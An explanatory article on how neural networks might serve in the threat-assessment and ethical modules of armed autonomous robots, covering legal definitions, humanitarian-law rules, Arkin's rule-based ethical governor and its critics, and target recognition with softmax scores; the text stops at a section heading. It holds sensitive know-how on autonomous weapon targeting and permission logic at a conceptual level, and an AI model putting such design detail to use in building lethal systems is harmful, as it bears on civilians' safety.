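# Neural Networks in the Ethical and Threat-Assessment Modules of Military Robots

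## What an armed robot decides, and where a neural network could fit

Military robots are uncrewed vehicles, aircraft and vessels that armed forces use to carry supplies, clear mines, watch territory and, increasingly, to fight. A person controls most armed robots from a distance and chooses what they fire at. But some weapons, once a person has switched them on, can find and strike a target without anyone confirming the shot. The software in such a weapon may perform threat assessment, which means estimating what an object or person is and how dangerous it is. It may also include an ethical module, which works out whether the applicable rules permit a proposed use of force.

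Neural networks learn from examples instead of following written instructions. They are a standard tool for recognising objects in images, which makes them an obvious candidate for threat assessment. Researchers have also trained them on moral judgements, so the ethical module could conceivably use one too. In either module, people often cannot explain why the network produced a particular output, yet under the law of armed conflict they are expected to judge whether an attack is lawful and to answer for it.

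### Autonomous weapon systems

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects targets and engages them (applies force to them) without further human intervention. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation whose mandate includes promoting the laws of war, gives essentially this definition in its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*. The US Department of Defense uses nearly the same words. The Congressional Research Service (2026) points out that the department's definition is based on the human operator's role rather than the sophistication of the technology.

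The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* treats target selection as the core of the definition of an autonomous weapon, because it separates autonomous weapons from decision-support systems, which inform a human's choice of target, and from weapons that deliver force against a target a human has already chosen. The same image-recognition network could be part of a decision-support system if it highlights a vehicle on a screen and an analyst decides what to do, or part of an autonomous weapon if its output triggers the missile.

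On 4 September 2026 a group of governmental experts, meeting under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, agreed on a broader description of lethal autonomous weapon systems. It covers any combination of weapons and other equipment that is "capable of" recognising a target, choosing it and fatally striking it without a human operator stepping in. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the group's chair recorded that what counts is a system's capability, not its intended purpose. The chair also said that personnel who pick out a particular enemy formation have determined the targets themselves, but if they specify only a class of targets, the system determines which objects in that class to strike and the description still applies.

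In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL:Talk!, 2026), the international lawyer Aurel Sari argues that the word "capable" may cover more than the delegates intended. In a military network, one sensor may spot a possible target, another computer may confirm it and a third machine may fire, and the combination can change from one strike to the next. If the text is read literally, a distant sensor could count as part of an autonomous weapon simply because its data might be used in a strike. This could make a strike hard to explain afterwards, since the relevant software may not be on the robot.

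None of these definitions requires artificial intelligence. A landmine meets the ICRC's definition, as do some loitering munitions (drones that circle over an area until they detect a target) and the rapid-firing guns that defend ships against incoming missiles. According to the ICRC, air-defence systems generally run simple, rule-based software. Mines aside, armed forces typically use such weapons against missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians, and almost always with an operator watching who can intervene. The case for neural networks becomes stronger as militaries relax these limits, because a fixed rule about speed and heading that may pick out a missile over open water will not pick out a camouflaged vehicle at the edge of a village.

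### One engagement, step by step

Suppose an army sends a tracked robot armed with missiles to guard a valley road for six hours, with orders to destroy enemy armoured vehicles. When an engagement starts, the robot has only arrays of numbers from its thermal camera and radar. They indicate something warm, about six metres long, 1,800 metres away and approaching at 30 kilometres an hour.

The software next classifies the object by comparing the data with a target profile, a general description of what the weapon may strike, such as the shape or heat signature of a type of vehicle. It returns a class and a confidence, for example "armoured personnel carrier, 0.91". A threat score then combines the class with the object's distance, heading and behaviour, so that the robot can rank objects by urgency. This score does not determine whether an attack would be lawful. A parked enemy tank can be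 a lawful target even if it scores low, and a frightened family driving fast towards a checkpoint may score high although they are protected from attack.

The ethical module decides whether to permit or refuse a strike. Its inputs might include the class and score, a map of hospitals and schools, an estimate of who is near the target, the expected blast area and the rules of engagement, which are a mission's orders on when force may or must be used. The best-known design, Ronald Arkin's ethical governor, uses explicit rules and can block a lethal action before the robot carries it out. If the module permits the strike, the fire-control system releases the weapon.

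Real weapons can be much simpler. In the ICRC's general account, a weapon only takes a sensor reading, matches it with a target profile and applies force. A landmine has neither the threat score nor the permission check, which a more elaborate robot might add.

A neural network could therefore be used in two places. In threat assessment, it would turn sensor data into a class, a confidence or a score. In the ethical module, it would turn a description of the situation into a verdict on whether to fire. Training is easier for threat assessment, because someone can usually establish whether the vehicle in a photograph was a personnel carrier. No instrument can establish whether a strike was permissible, so an ethical module would have to learn from the verdicts of people, who disagree about which strikes are permissible.

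An ethical module runs after the classifier and relies on its labels, so if the classifier labels a school bus as a troop carrier, even a faultless permission check may approve the strike. If the classifier is right 95 times in 100, and the permission check is right 95 times in 100 when it receives correct inputs, both steps will be right only about 90 times in 100.

### The rules a strike has to satisfy

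International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, applies to autonomous weapons as it does to any other weapon, but no treaty has yet been written specifically for them. In November 2026 states agreed to spend two more years developing an international instrument but did not agree to negotiate a binding one, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Three existing rules are the most important for these weapons.

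The principle of distinction requires parties to a conflict to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. Civilians lose this protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. Soldiers gain protection when they are surrendering, wounded or otherwise defenceless. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

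Proportionality prohibits an attack when the civilian harm the attacker should expect would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The attacker must judge this before the attack, based on what is reasonably foreseeable, and must include indirect harm, such as the failure of a water supply after a strike on a power line. The law doesn't specify how much civilian harm a given military advantage can justify.

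Precautions are the steps an attacker must take to spare civilians. They include doing everything feasible to verify the target, choosing weapons and methods that reduce civilian harm, giving effective warning where circumstances allow, and cancelling or suspending an attack that turns out to be unlawful. "Feasible" means practically possible given the circumstances, including humanitarian and military considerations.

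For some targets, distinction is nearly a recognition problem. An enemy submarine is a military objective by its nature, and its sonar signature differs from a merchant ship's. But a civilian truck is a military objective only while soldiers are using it for a military purpose, so a classifier that correctly outputs "truck" hasn't determined whether it is one. In an ICRC example, similar trucks full of fleeing civilians could easily trigger a weapon set to strike utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over. Distinction is even harder with people, because a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender can look to a sensor much like one about to raise it.

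The ICRC concludes from such cases that machines can carry out technical tasks, but the humans who plan, decide upon or execute an attack must determine whether it is lawful and remain accountable for that determination. It resists saying that an autonomous weapon makes a decision, since a person always decides to launch it. It also holds that a technical safeguard aboard a weapon does not by itself fulfil the duty to take precautions. By that reasoning, an ethical module could assist a commander, perhaps considerably, but its approval would never establish that an attack is lawful.

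### When the law examines a lethal decision

Legal review of a weapon begins before an army fields it. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, requires its parties to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon in some or all circumstances. Because the review isn't tied to a particular battle, reviewers need to know how the weapon will behave in all the conditions in which the armed forces expect to use it.

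A commander who sends the robot into the valley does not know which vehicle will trigger a strike, or when. The ICRC therefore holds that, when activating the weapon, the commander must be satisfied that every strike it might make over those six hours would be lawful, allowing for foreseeable changes such as refugees coming down the road. The ICRC considers the attack to begin at activation, but acknowledges that opinions differ.

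Afterwards, investigators may need to establish why the robot fired at a particular vehicle and whether a person is answerable for the result. They cannot determine either from the robot's average performance. A weapon that is right 99 times in 100 may have properly passed its review, but the investigation will be about the one case it got wrong.

### What a neural network computes

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Engineers arrange the arithmetic in layers, and one basic layer computes

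y = σ(Wx + b)

Here x is a list of input numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a thermal image. W is a table of weights, which set how strongly each input affects each output. b is a list of offsets, one for each output, and σ is a fixed nonlinear function applied to the result. The outputs y become the inputs of the next layer.

For example, a single output might have two inputs, a warmth of 0.8 and a speed of 0.3. If the weights are 2 and −1 and the offset is −0.5, the sum is 2 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.8. A common choice of σ, the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns a sum z of 0.8 into about 0.69. Without the bending that σ introduces, a stack of layers would be equivalent to one weighted sum, and the network could not learn that a feature's meaning depends on the setting. A classifier's last layer typically produces one number per class, and the software converts these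 numbers into scores such as the 0.91 for the personnel carrier.

Nobody types in the weights. Engineers start from random values and show the network a large set of examples with the right answers attached. For each batch of examples a program measures the error, L, and calculates how L would change if each weight w moved slightly. It then adjusts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error:

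w ← w − η ∂L/∂w

where η is a small number that sets the size of the step. After many thousands of repetitions the network usually classifies the training images well and, if the training went properly, similar images that it has never processed. This is a form of machine learning, in which, as the ICRC puts it, a system learns patterns from data and uses them to carry out a task. At no point does anyone write down that personnel carriers have tracks or wheels.

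So no single weight contains a reason. Connecting an image of 100 by 100 pixels to a layer of 500 outputs takes five million weights. If one of them is 0.37, that number sets how much one pixel adds to one intermediate sum, but its effect on the final answer depends on the other pixels, the other weights in the sum and every later layer. Engineers could shuffle the 500 outputs, moving their connections along with them, and the network would classify every image exactly as before. Researchers can recover some of what a network has learned, but this takes separate analysis. A lawyer can read a written rule such as "do not fire within 300 metres of a hospital" without that analysis and object to the distance.

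### Three meanings of "black box"

Critics of military AI often call neural networks black boxes, a phrase that covers at least three separate problems. One is the difficulty just described, which is the usual sense of opacity: people can inspect a network's internals but can't read a reason in them. Article 36, a disarmament group named after the treaty provision on weapon reviews, says opacity hinders users' understanding of a weapon, which makes it harder to predict what the weapon will do and to hold people accountable for it. The group proposes a legal requirement of "explicability", which would rule out some kinds of system.

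A weapon can be unpredictable without being opaque. A landmine has a simple mechanism, yet the soldier who lays it cannot know who will step on it. An ordinary classifier whose weights are frozen after training gives the same output whenever it receives the same input, even if nobody can interpret those weights. But testers cannot fully foresee how it will respond to inputs unlike those they tried.

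The ICRC argues that opaque functioning "may" prevent people from understanding, predicting or explaining a weapon's output, and moves rather quickly to the conclusion that such a weapon is indiscriminate by nature, because using it amounts to firing blind. The argument is strong for a network that continues to learn after activation, or for one that is used in a crowded street after training on images of empty desert. It is weaker for a frozen network that engineers have tested on thousands of radar tracks and that a navy uses only against missiles at sea. The ICRC's proposed ban is inconsistent on this case. One version covers weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, while another adds the weapon's functioning. A frozen and well-tested network might meet the requirement for effects but not the one for functioning.

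States have not agreed on this. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the experts' report of September 2026 dropped references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, and Russia and the United States were among the states that weakened the text.

The remaining problem is secrecy. A manufacturer may treat its source code and training data as trade secrets, and an army may classify its test results. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye said at the September session that nothing in the report should be read as requiring states to share proprietary technologies, source code or training data sets. Secrecy can keep an outside investigator from seeing how even the simplest rule-based program works. Disclosure would solve that problem by letting the investigator read the rules, but disclosing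 a neural network would provide several million numbers instead of readable rules.

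## How a rule-based ethical module decides whether a robot may fire

Arkin's ethical governor checks each lethal action that a robot's control software proposes and blocks any that break its rules. Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, developed it with colleagues in a three-year project for the US Army. In the project's final report, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (2009), he describes the aim as an artificial "conscience" that keeps a robot within the laws of war and its rules of engagement. The ethical governor is named after the governor that James Watt designed to keep a steam engine running safely.

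The governor contains no neural network. People wrote all of its rules and others can read them, so it can serve as a baseline for any network that might do the same job.

### From a proposed shot to a verdict

The governor sits between the controller, which chooses the robot's actions, and the weapons. When the controller proposes a shot, a component called the evidence generator gathers the sensor data, the proposed action, the mission's boundaries and any outside intelligence. It turns them into true-or-false statements, such as "the target is inside the kill zone" (the area in which commanders have authorised attacks) or "the target is near a medical facility". It posts these statements on the evidence blackboard, a shared store that the rest of the governor reads. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner explain in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (2012) that the governor recomputes this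 evidence every time the controller proposes an action.

The governor identifies targets using the robot's perception system, which supplies a pair (p, λ), where p is a class, such as "combatant", and λ is the certainty of that classification. Before the mission, planners set a threshold τ for each class. If λ is below τ, the robot may not attack, but it can try to get a better look.

Each rule is a record called a constraint. The prototype's rule on cultural property looks like this:

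| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Type | Prohibition |
| Origin | Laws of war |
| Active | Yes |
| Brief description | Cultural proximity prohibition |
| Full description | Bars attacks on cultural property, including buildings dedicated to religion, art or science |
| Logical form | TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark |

Another field assigns the constraint to a category, such as discrimination or proportionality, so that the software can process constraints in order. The governor skips inactive constraints, uses the type to tell a prohibition from an obligation, and tests the logical form against the evidence. The origin and the descriptions are for human readers. In this record, the full description bars attacks on cultural property, but the logical form blocks attacks on anything *near* cultural property. Whoever translated the rule made that choice, and someone also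 has to decide how many metres count as near.

The main procedure runs only while a person has authorised lethal force, the attack serves a military need and someone has accepted responsibility for it. A component called the constraint interpreter then evaluates the rules. If F₁ … Fₘ are the active prohibitions and O₁ … Oₙ are the active obligations, the robot may fire only if

λ ≥ τ, and not (F₁ or … or Fₘ), and (O₁ or … or Oₙ), and a proportionate attack is available.

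The module lets the robot fire only if no prohibition forbids the shot and at least one obligation requires it. Requiring an obligation makes the module stricter than the law, which permits many attacks that no mission needs. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan argue in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (2009) that permissibility alone is inadequate. In their design, the rules of engagement must state in advance which targets the robot has to attack, partly to make it easy to identify who wrote and accepted those orders.

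If a test fails, the interpreter sends a suppression message to the lethality permitter, the gate between the controller and the weapons, and informs the operator which constraint caused the suppression. If the target has surrendered or is wounded, the governor also notifies friendly forces so that they can take the target prisoner.

The module checks proportionality last, by searching for an acceptable combination of weapon and release position. The collateral damage estimator starts with the weapon most effective against the target and considers the positions from which the robot could release it. It discards any position that would violate a prohibition, for example because the blast would reach a hospital, and keeps the one with the least predicted harm. Then it compares that harm with a limit that depends on the target's military necessity, scored from 1 to 5. In the prototype's table,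 a score of 1 allows no collateral damage, 2 allows low damage, 3 and 4 allow medium damage, and 5 allows high damage. If the harm exceeds the limit, the estimator tries a less effective weapon. If no weapons remain, the robot does not fire.

People can criticise the procedure line by line because it is written down. The search stops at the first weapon that stays within the limit, so it may never test a smaller one that would harm fewer civilians. That fits poorly with the duty to choose weapons and methods that reduce civilian harm. A programmer could fix it by changing the loop. Arkin's group revised the main algorithm. An early listing went straight from optimising proportionality to engaging the target, although the search could already report failure. A later listing adds an explicit rule that the robot must not fire if it can't achieve proportionality.

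### An example with invented numbers

Suppose planners have set τ at 0.90 for armoured vehicles and defined "near" a landmark as within 200 metres for the robot guarding the valley road. The robot's orders contain one obligation, to engage enemy armoured vehicles inside the kill zone. An enemy personnel carrier enters the zone and stops 80 metres from a shrine.

The classifier returns "armoured personnel carrier, 0.91", which is above the threshold. The map includes the shrine, so the evidence generator posts the statement that the target is near a cultural landmark. The prohibition therefore applies, and the governor blocks the shot. The operator receives the rule's name, its origin in the laws of war and its full description. An operator who thinks this is a mistake can check the position of the shrine, the 200-metre distance or the rule itself.

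Now suppose the map lacks the shrine. The carrier and the rules are the same, but nothing triggers the prohibition. The obligation is true, so the robot fires if the target has a necessity score of 3 and the predicted damage is low. Misclassifying an object can have the same effect, as the last two rows below show for a farm tractor on an open stretch of road.

| What is on the road | What the governor receives | Prohibition true? | Obligation true? | Result |
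|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrier by a shrine | Carrier, 0.91; shrine nearby | Yes | Yes | Hold fire |
| Carrier by a shrine | Carrier, 0.91; no landmark | No | Yes | Fire |
| Farm tractor | Tractor, 0.91; no landmark | No | No | Hold fire |
| Farm tractor | Carrier, 0.91; no landmark | No | Yes | Fire |

In the last row, the governor has followed all its rules. Its log would record that it allowed the shot because an enemy armoured vehicle was inside the kill zone and no prohibition applied, but this reason would be false. An investigator could trace the error to the label "carrier" within minutes. But if a neural network produced that label, the governor's log would not show why.

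The certainty threshold is a weak protection against misclassification. It stops the robot from firing on a label with a certainty of 0.89, but it cannot stop the robot from firing on a wrong label whose certainty is above the threshold. The protection also depends on how closely the classifier's certainty scores match its actual accuracy.

### What the simulations tested

Arkin's group ran the governor in MissionLab, a robot mission simulator, with a simulated drone hunting enemy troops and vehicles. They set the controller to attack every enemy it identified, so any restraint had to come from the governor.

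In one scenario, the drone found enemy fighters gathered at a funeral inside a kill zone. The scenario loosely followed a news report from 2006, when the US military declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral. The prototype treated the cemetery as a cultural landmark, so the cultural proximity rule evaluated to true and the governor suppressed the attack.

Another scenario tested proportionality. The drone found an enemy convoy with a hospital to the west, an apartment building to the north and a taxi to the south. No prohibition ruled out an attack, and the drone's orders required it to engage enemy convoys. The estimator began with a 500-pound bomb, which had an invented effectiveness of 90 per cent against a small convoy and endangered civilians within 2,000 feet. It rejected a release position that would have damaged the hospital. It eventually found one that spared both buildings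 but might kill the people in the taxi, and the governor permitted the attack.

The published procedure would have ended the search there. The drone also carried Hellfire missiles, with an assumed effectiveness of 20 per cent and a danger radius for civilians of only 20 feet. The software never compared the two weapons, though a military lawyer might well accept the bomb because it was much more likely to destroy the convoy.

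Both scenarios gave the governor correct facts. In their survey of such programs, *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, Dennis and Fisher (2018) point out that the case studies supply the necessary information up front. They quote the governor's designers, who call accurate target discrimination "a major assumption of this research". Arkin and colleagues later conceded that such discrimination was beyond the state of the art in most situations, but they expected robots to surpass people eventually because robots can use more kinds of sensor, process data faster and draw on many vantage points at once.

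The simulations therefore show that the program applies its rules correctly when its facts are correct. They provide no evidence about how often the facts would be correct in a real valley, or whether the robot would harm fewer civilians than soldiers do. Arkin told Weng (2017), in *Technical challenges in machine ethics*, that the prototype was "just one way to do it" and that his group never intended it for use in the field.

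### Accepting responsibility before the mission

A companion program, the responsibility advisor, is used by the people who send the robot out. It first verifies that the operator has authorisation and checks the date of their last training. The operator then selects a mission and goes through its obligations one at a time, ticking a box for each. The obligations are written in plain language and shown alongside related cases from the news. The advisor next shows any prohibitions that have changed since the training date. The operator then types their name to accept responsibility, and the advisor passes the constraints to the governor.

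It also controls overrides. The governor sets a variable called permission-to-fire to true or false, and an override reverses it:

final permission = governor's permission XOR override

XOR, or "exclusive or", is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true, so an override reverses the decision on whether to fire. One operator can stop a shot immediately, but forcing a shot that the governor has blocked takes coded authorisation from two people, ideally the operator and an immediate superior. The operator also has to acknowledge each violated constraint, and the system then reports the override to higher authorities. In an article by the technology writer Paul Hyman, Arkin says he hopes that sending such reports to military lawyers would discourage soldiers from making illegal attacks.

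Arkin and colleagues suggest that designers might omit the power to force a shot, so that the system could "only err on the side of not firing". That is true only of errors from the override. A wrong label, as in the tractor example, can still make the governor permit a shot that it should have blocked.

The advisor has had only a small test. An experimenter played an inexperienced user in two missions, one based on the cemetery and one on video footage in which a helicopter crew received an order to kill a wounded man. The program displayed the relevant obligations and prohibitions both times. The group left it to later experiments to test whether real operators would understand the screens or act more lawfully after reading them. Even an operator who reads everything carefully accepts responsibility for a list of rules that doesn't show how often the classifier mistakes tractors for troop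 carriers, which may be what the operator most needs to know.

### Restricting weapons after a mistake

Another component, the ethical adaptor, reacts when an attack does more damage than the robot predicted. It keeps a running number that Arkin's group calls guilt, though they stress that the robot feels nothing. After each attack, it adds

guilt = a × (σ₁β₁ + σ₂β₂ + σ₃β₃ + σ₄β₄)

Each β measures one kind of harm and each σ is its weight, while a is a scaling factor that gets smaller as the mission becomes more important. In the group's demonstration, a drone dropped a bomb after predicting no civilian harm. The bomb killed two civilians and badly damaged a building. No friendly soldiers died, so the first term was zero. The remaining terms gave

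0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 57.75

This was enough to disable the drone's bombs for the rest of the mission. The drone attacked a second target with a missile and again caused more harm than it had predicted, which raised its guilt to the maximum of 100. The adaptor then switched off every weapon. Guilt never falls during a mission, and the weapons stay off until an operator overrides the adaptor or people review what happened.

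Arkin and colleagues chose the weights arbitrarily and say so. The two deaths themselves add only 1.5 points, exceeding the permitted level of civilian deaths adds 37.5, and the damaged building adds 18.75, for a total of 57.75. On a high-priority mission, a falls to 0.5 and the same harm produces 38.5 points. Many people would object to these numbers, and they can because each one is labelled. A similar trade-off learned by a neural network would be spread across the network's weights and much harder to find.

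Like the governor, the adaptor depends on the information it receives. In the demonstration, forces on the ground discovered the two deaths. If a drone receives no information about whom it killed, the adaptor adds no guilt for those deaths.

### Arkin's case against a neural ethical module

In the interview with Weng, Arkin contrasts neural networks with deontic logic, a logic of prohibitions, permissions and obligations. A system built on such a logic can explain its reasoning to a person. Neural networks may give good results, he says, but "provide no explanatory capability to humans after the decision". Most of his own work used simpler logic, because the relevant rules are so explicit, but it has the same advantage. The governor can report which constraint stopped a shot because it decides by checking those constraints directly.

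Arkin and colleagues also cite responsibility when they advise against "subsymbolic" learning, a term that includes neural networks, in any of the ethical components. They were responding to the philosopher Andreas Matthias, who had argued that operators cannot fairly be held responsible for a machine that learns, because they can no longer predict its behaviour. Arkin and colleagues do allow changes to the written constraints, provided that the operator is told about them before the next mission and that learning changes nothing during a mission.

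Arkin told Weng that his group had kept learning out of the military system for fear that a robot would "start to generalize the targets in the field". A robot that destroys several trucks carrying rockets might learn to treat all trucks as targets, even though nobody had approved that wider category. He accepts learning after the action, since people can check the result.

This last worry doesn't apply if engineers freeze the network's weights before the mission, because the robot then cannot widen its categories in the field, though the network may already have learned a category that is too wide. The argument about explanation applies to frozen networks too, and it is the stronger of the two.

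The design allowed for other methods. The prototype's constraint interpreter was a small logic program written in Lisp, but the group considered its exact form unimportant because engineers could substitute a more sophisticated reasoning engine. They also thought that reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards, might one day set the adaptor's parameters. In principle, an engineer could replace the interpreter with a neural network that receives the same facts and returns the same kind of verdict. However, the network wouldn't name a violated constraint unless someone built that in separately, and people would then need to check that the named constraint really caused the verdict.

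Arkin's objection to neural networks applies to the ethical components, not to whatever produces the pair (p, λ), which today would very likely be a neural network. People could then read the robot's rules but could not see why the network produced the inputs those rules depend on.

### Can rules cover a battlefield?

William Fleischman, in *Why We Should Not Build Autonomous Robotic Weapons*, argues that the governor's goal is impossible. He draws on Gerdes and Øhrstrøm, who concluded that a formal system for all moral reasoning would need a complete description of every relevant rule and aspect of the situation, amounting to "a God's eye view". They thought programmers might still formalise important parts of ethics for a specific context. Fleischman replies that combat is too fluid to count as such a context.

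Arkin's claim is narrower than the one this objection addresses. He told Weng that his group doesn't try to encode all the laws of war. He would use such robots only in narrow situations, such as clearing a building or countering a sniper, and only in high-intensity fighting between states, not in counterinsurgency, where fighters and civilians mix. These limits might keep the list of rules short.

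A short list of rules can still be hard to apply. In a building, two of the essential rules are not to shoot civilians and not to shoot anyone who has surrendered. These are easy to write down, but the robot would have to recognise surrender in a dark room full of smoke, from someone who may be injured or holding a tool. To do this, it must turn sensor data into facts that a reasoner can use, a step Dennis and Fisher call a particularly under-explored part of the field. Fleischman's objection is more convincing when he applies it to the facts than to the rules.

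Both sides cite the USS *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in July 1988 and killed all 290 people aboard. In a 2017 occasional paper from UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, Arkin attributes the disaster partly to stressed people fitting new information to what they already believed, and argues that designers could build robots without that weakness. Fleischman blames the software design, because the ship's combat system had confused the airliner's track label with one used for a fighter jet. The two explanations are compatible, but if Fleischman is right about the label, a governor that received the same data would have recorded the airliner on its blackboard as a hostile fighter.

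Another difficulty, which Arkin concedes in the UNODA paper, is that ethical rules tend to be abstract and imprecise and often conflict. When a prohibition conflicts with an obligation, the prohibition overrides it. This approach is clear and cautious, but it means the governor can only block a shot. If an enemy vehicle near a shrine is about to fire on a village, the governor will block the shot that might save the village, unless someone foresaw the case and wrote a different rule.

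### Putting numbers on proportionality

Unlike the governor's other tests, which check whether something is true, proportionality requires comparing civilian harm with military advantage, and the two have no common unit. The prototype works around this with its table, which shows whether the predicted level of harm is acceptable for the target's necessity score. A person assigns the score, and the estimator predicts the harm. The group calls the table's values purely hypothetical and offers no method for finding better ones.

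A defender of the table could answer that commanders already weigh lives against military advantage, often under pressure and without recording how. With a table, someone must at least decide in advance, and other people can then dispute the entry. This is an advantage over a neural network trained to output "proportionate" or "excessive", because nobody would have explicitly chosen how the network weighs lives against military advantage.

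But the table leaves out much of what the law includes. The estimator uses blast radii to predict deaths and structural damage, so it would miss indirect harm such as a failed water supply. A necessity score set before the mission can also become outdated. A bridge that was vital at dawn may be worthless by noon if the enemy has already crossed it. Unless a person or another program updated the score, the governor would weigh the predicted harm of a noon attack against the bridge's necessity at dawn. The search seems useful for choosing a weapon and a release point once a person has decided how much harm the target could justify, but it doesn't replace that decision.

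### The charge of an ethical smoke-screen

In *Just say “no!” to lethal autonomous robotic weapons*, Fleischman calls research on ethical governors immoral and an "ethical smoke-screen" that legitimises the development of autonomous weapons. He suggests in his other paper that this research may also ease the consciences of the people who take part.

Arkin has written that he does not advocate using robots as weapons. He considers their use largely inevitable, wants to ensure that international law restrains them, and accepts that public discussion might lead to an outright ban. His project also published a survey with results that were awkward for its sponsor. In it, 56 per cent of participants found it unacceptable for an autonomous robot to take a human life, although the typical participant had a positive attitude towards robots.

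The charge is a prediction that officials will treat a governor as proof that someone has solved the problem, so neither side can settle it by appealing to motives. The published record on the governor gives that prediction little support. Hyman reported that nobody outside the Defense Department knew whether the department would use the design, and Arkin said that researchers in his position get "little or no feedback". In the UNODA paper, Arkin put battlefield use of ethical autonomy a decade or two away. The worry is still reasonable, because people can easily remember a video of a simulated drone sparing a funeral and forget that it assumes the drone has already identified what it is looking at.

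In *Algorithmic moral control of war robots*, Matthias argues more specifically that the steam engine is a misleading comparison because it hides a conflict of interest. The owner of an engine wants the governor to work, since an engine that runs too fast may wreck itself. An army may want to take the shot that its ethical governor blocks, and the army sets the thresholds, assigns the necessity scores and holds both override keys. Matthias's conclusion that effective control is impossible in the proposed design goes too far, because armies already accept rules of engagement that forbid shots they want to take. But the conflict of interest does mean that the governor's restraint depends on the institution that configures it, and that outsiders need access to the settings as well as the rules.

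### Limits from the theory of computation

In *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014) argue that no computer can always make the right moral choice, even when it has all the information and one option is clearly better. They start from the fact that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop on that input (the halting problem).

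Suppose a program A could decide whether any program stops on a given input. An engineer could then write a program A′ that takes the code of any program B and uses A to check whether B stops when given its own code as input. If A outputs "yes", A′ loops forever, and if A outputs "no", A′ stops. Now give A′ its own code. If A′ stops, A must have output "no", and if A′ loops forever, A must have output "yes". Both outputs are wrong, so A cannot exist.

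Englert and colleagues extend this to the more practical question of whether any input can make a given program reach a particular instruction, such as one that causes a crash. For any program B with a fixed input, one can write a second program that takes an input of length n, runs the first n steps of B and jumps to a marked instruction if B has stopped by then. Some input reaches that instruction if and only if B eventually stops, so a general test for reaching it would solve the halting problem. Their military example is a drone that lands on self-driving vehicles, inspects the control software and must use deadly force if and only if the software is malicious, a judgment no program can make correctly in every case.

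Englert and colleagues' theorem is sound, but it has little bearing on the governor, which evaluates a finite list of true-or-false conditions and always finishes. The governor doesn't have to predict what arbitrary programs will do. Englert and colleagues acknowledge that the cases their theorem covers may be rare and artificial, and they don't say whether a human inspector would do better. The theorem also applies to neural networks running on ordinary computers, so it is no reason to prefer a network to written rules.

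A cautious rule can also change which mistakes the drone makes. If the drone fires only after finding an input that triggers the malicious instruction, it will never attack a vehicle because of harmless software, but it may go on searching while a malicious program drives a convoy into a crowd. Englert and colleagues fear that governments will misuse the theorem to excuse a wrongful killing as a provably unavoidable exception.

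They oppose developing these weapons, but if states build them anyway, they want manufacturers to supply a precise specification, the software and a computer-checkable proof that the software meets the specification. Because of the halting problem, no single method can verify every program, but engineers can still prove things about a particular one. The governor would be a good candidate because its central requirement is easy to state: the permitter never releases a weapon while a prohibition is true. A proof of that would hold whatever facts were on the blackboard, even false ones.

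## How neural networks recognise targets and estimate threat

On a modern armed robot, a neural network would probably supply many of the facts that an ethical module needs. Automatic target recognition is the task of finding and identifying objects in sensor data. Threat evaluation then ranks those objects by how dangerous they appear. Neural networks dominate current research on recognition, but many published threat-evaluation methods still use written rules or explicit probabilities.

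### From a sensor reading to a class score

Many recognition systems follow a sequence that Lincoln Laboratory, a US defence research centre, proposed in 1993 for synthetic aperture radar (SAR). SAR combines radar echoes from a moving aircraft or satellite into a detailed image of the ground, and it works at night and through cloud. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes three steps. Software first scans the whole image and discards regions that obviously contain no target. It then separates real objects from natural clutter in the remaining regions, and finally gives each object a class. Some newer networks do all of this in a single pass and return labelled boxes.

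Until the 2010s, engineers mostly hand-designed the features that a classifier compared, such as texture or the pattern of strong reflections. A neural network learns its own features. In a convolutional network, which is commonly used for images, a small grid of weights slides across the picture and computes a weighted sum at every position. The first layers typically respond to edges and bright points, and later layers combine these into larger patterns, such as a row of wheels. *Neuro-Symbolic AI for Military Applications* (Hagos and Rawat, 2024) describes the resulting lack of transparency as a trade-off for handling such complex data.

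The usual formula for converting the last layer's raw scores, z, into numbers between 0 and 1 is called softmax:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ)

Suppose the network on the valley road has three classes, and its raw scores are 3.1 for an armoured personnel carrier, 0.5 for a truck and −0.6 for a tractor. The exponentials are about 22.2, 1.65 and 0.55, which add up to 24.4. Dividing each by the total gives 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02, so the software reports "armoured personnel carrier, 0.91".

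This 0.91 is easy to misread because softmax forces the scores to add up to one and uses only the differences between the raw scores. With two classes, raw scores of 6.5 and 4.2 give 0.91, and so do raw scores of 1.5 and −0.8, even if the second pair reflects a much poorer match with both classes. If a combine harvester appears and the network has no class for it, the software still divides the full 1.00 among carrier, truck and tractor. Engineers can add an "unknown" class, but then they have to decide which unknown objects to train it on.

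Radar makes classification harder because a vehicle's image depends on which of its surfaces reflect the signal back. Zhou and colleagues explain that even a small change in viewing angle can alter the strongest reflections. Two images of the same tank can therefore look quite different, and images of different vehicles may look alike.

### From a class to a threat ranking

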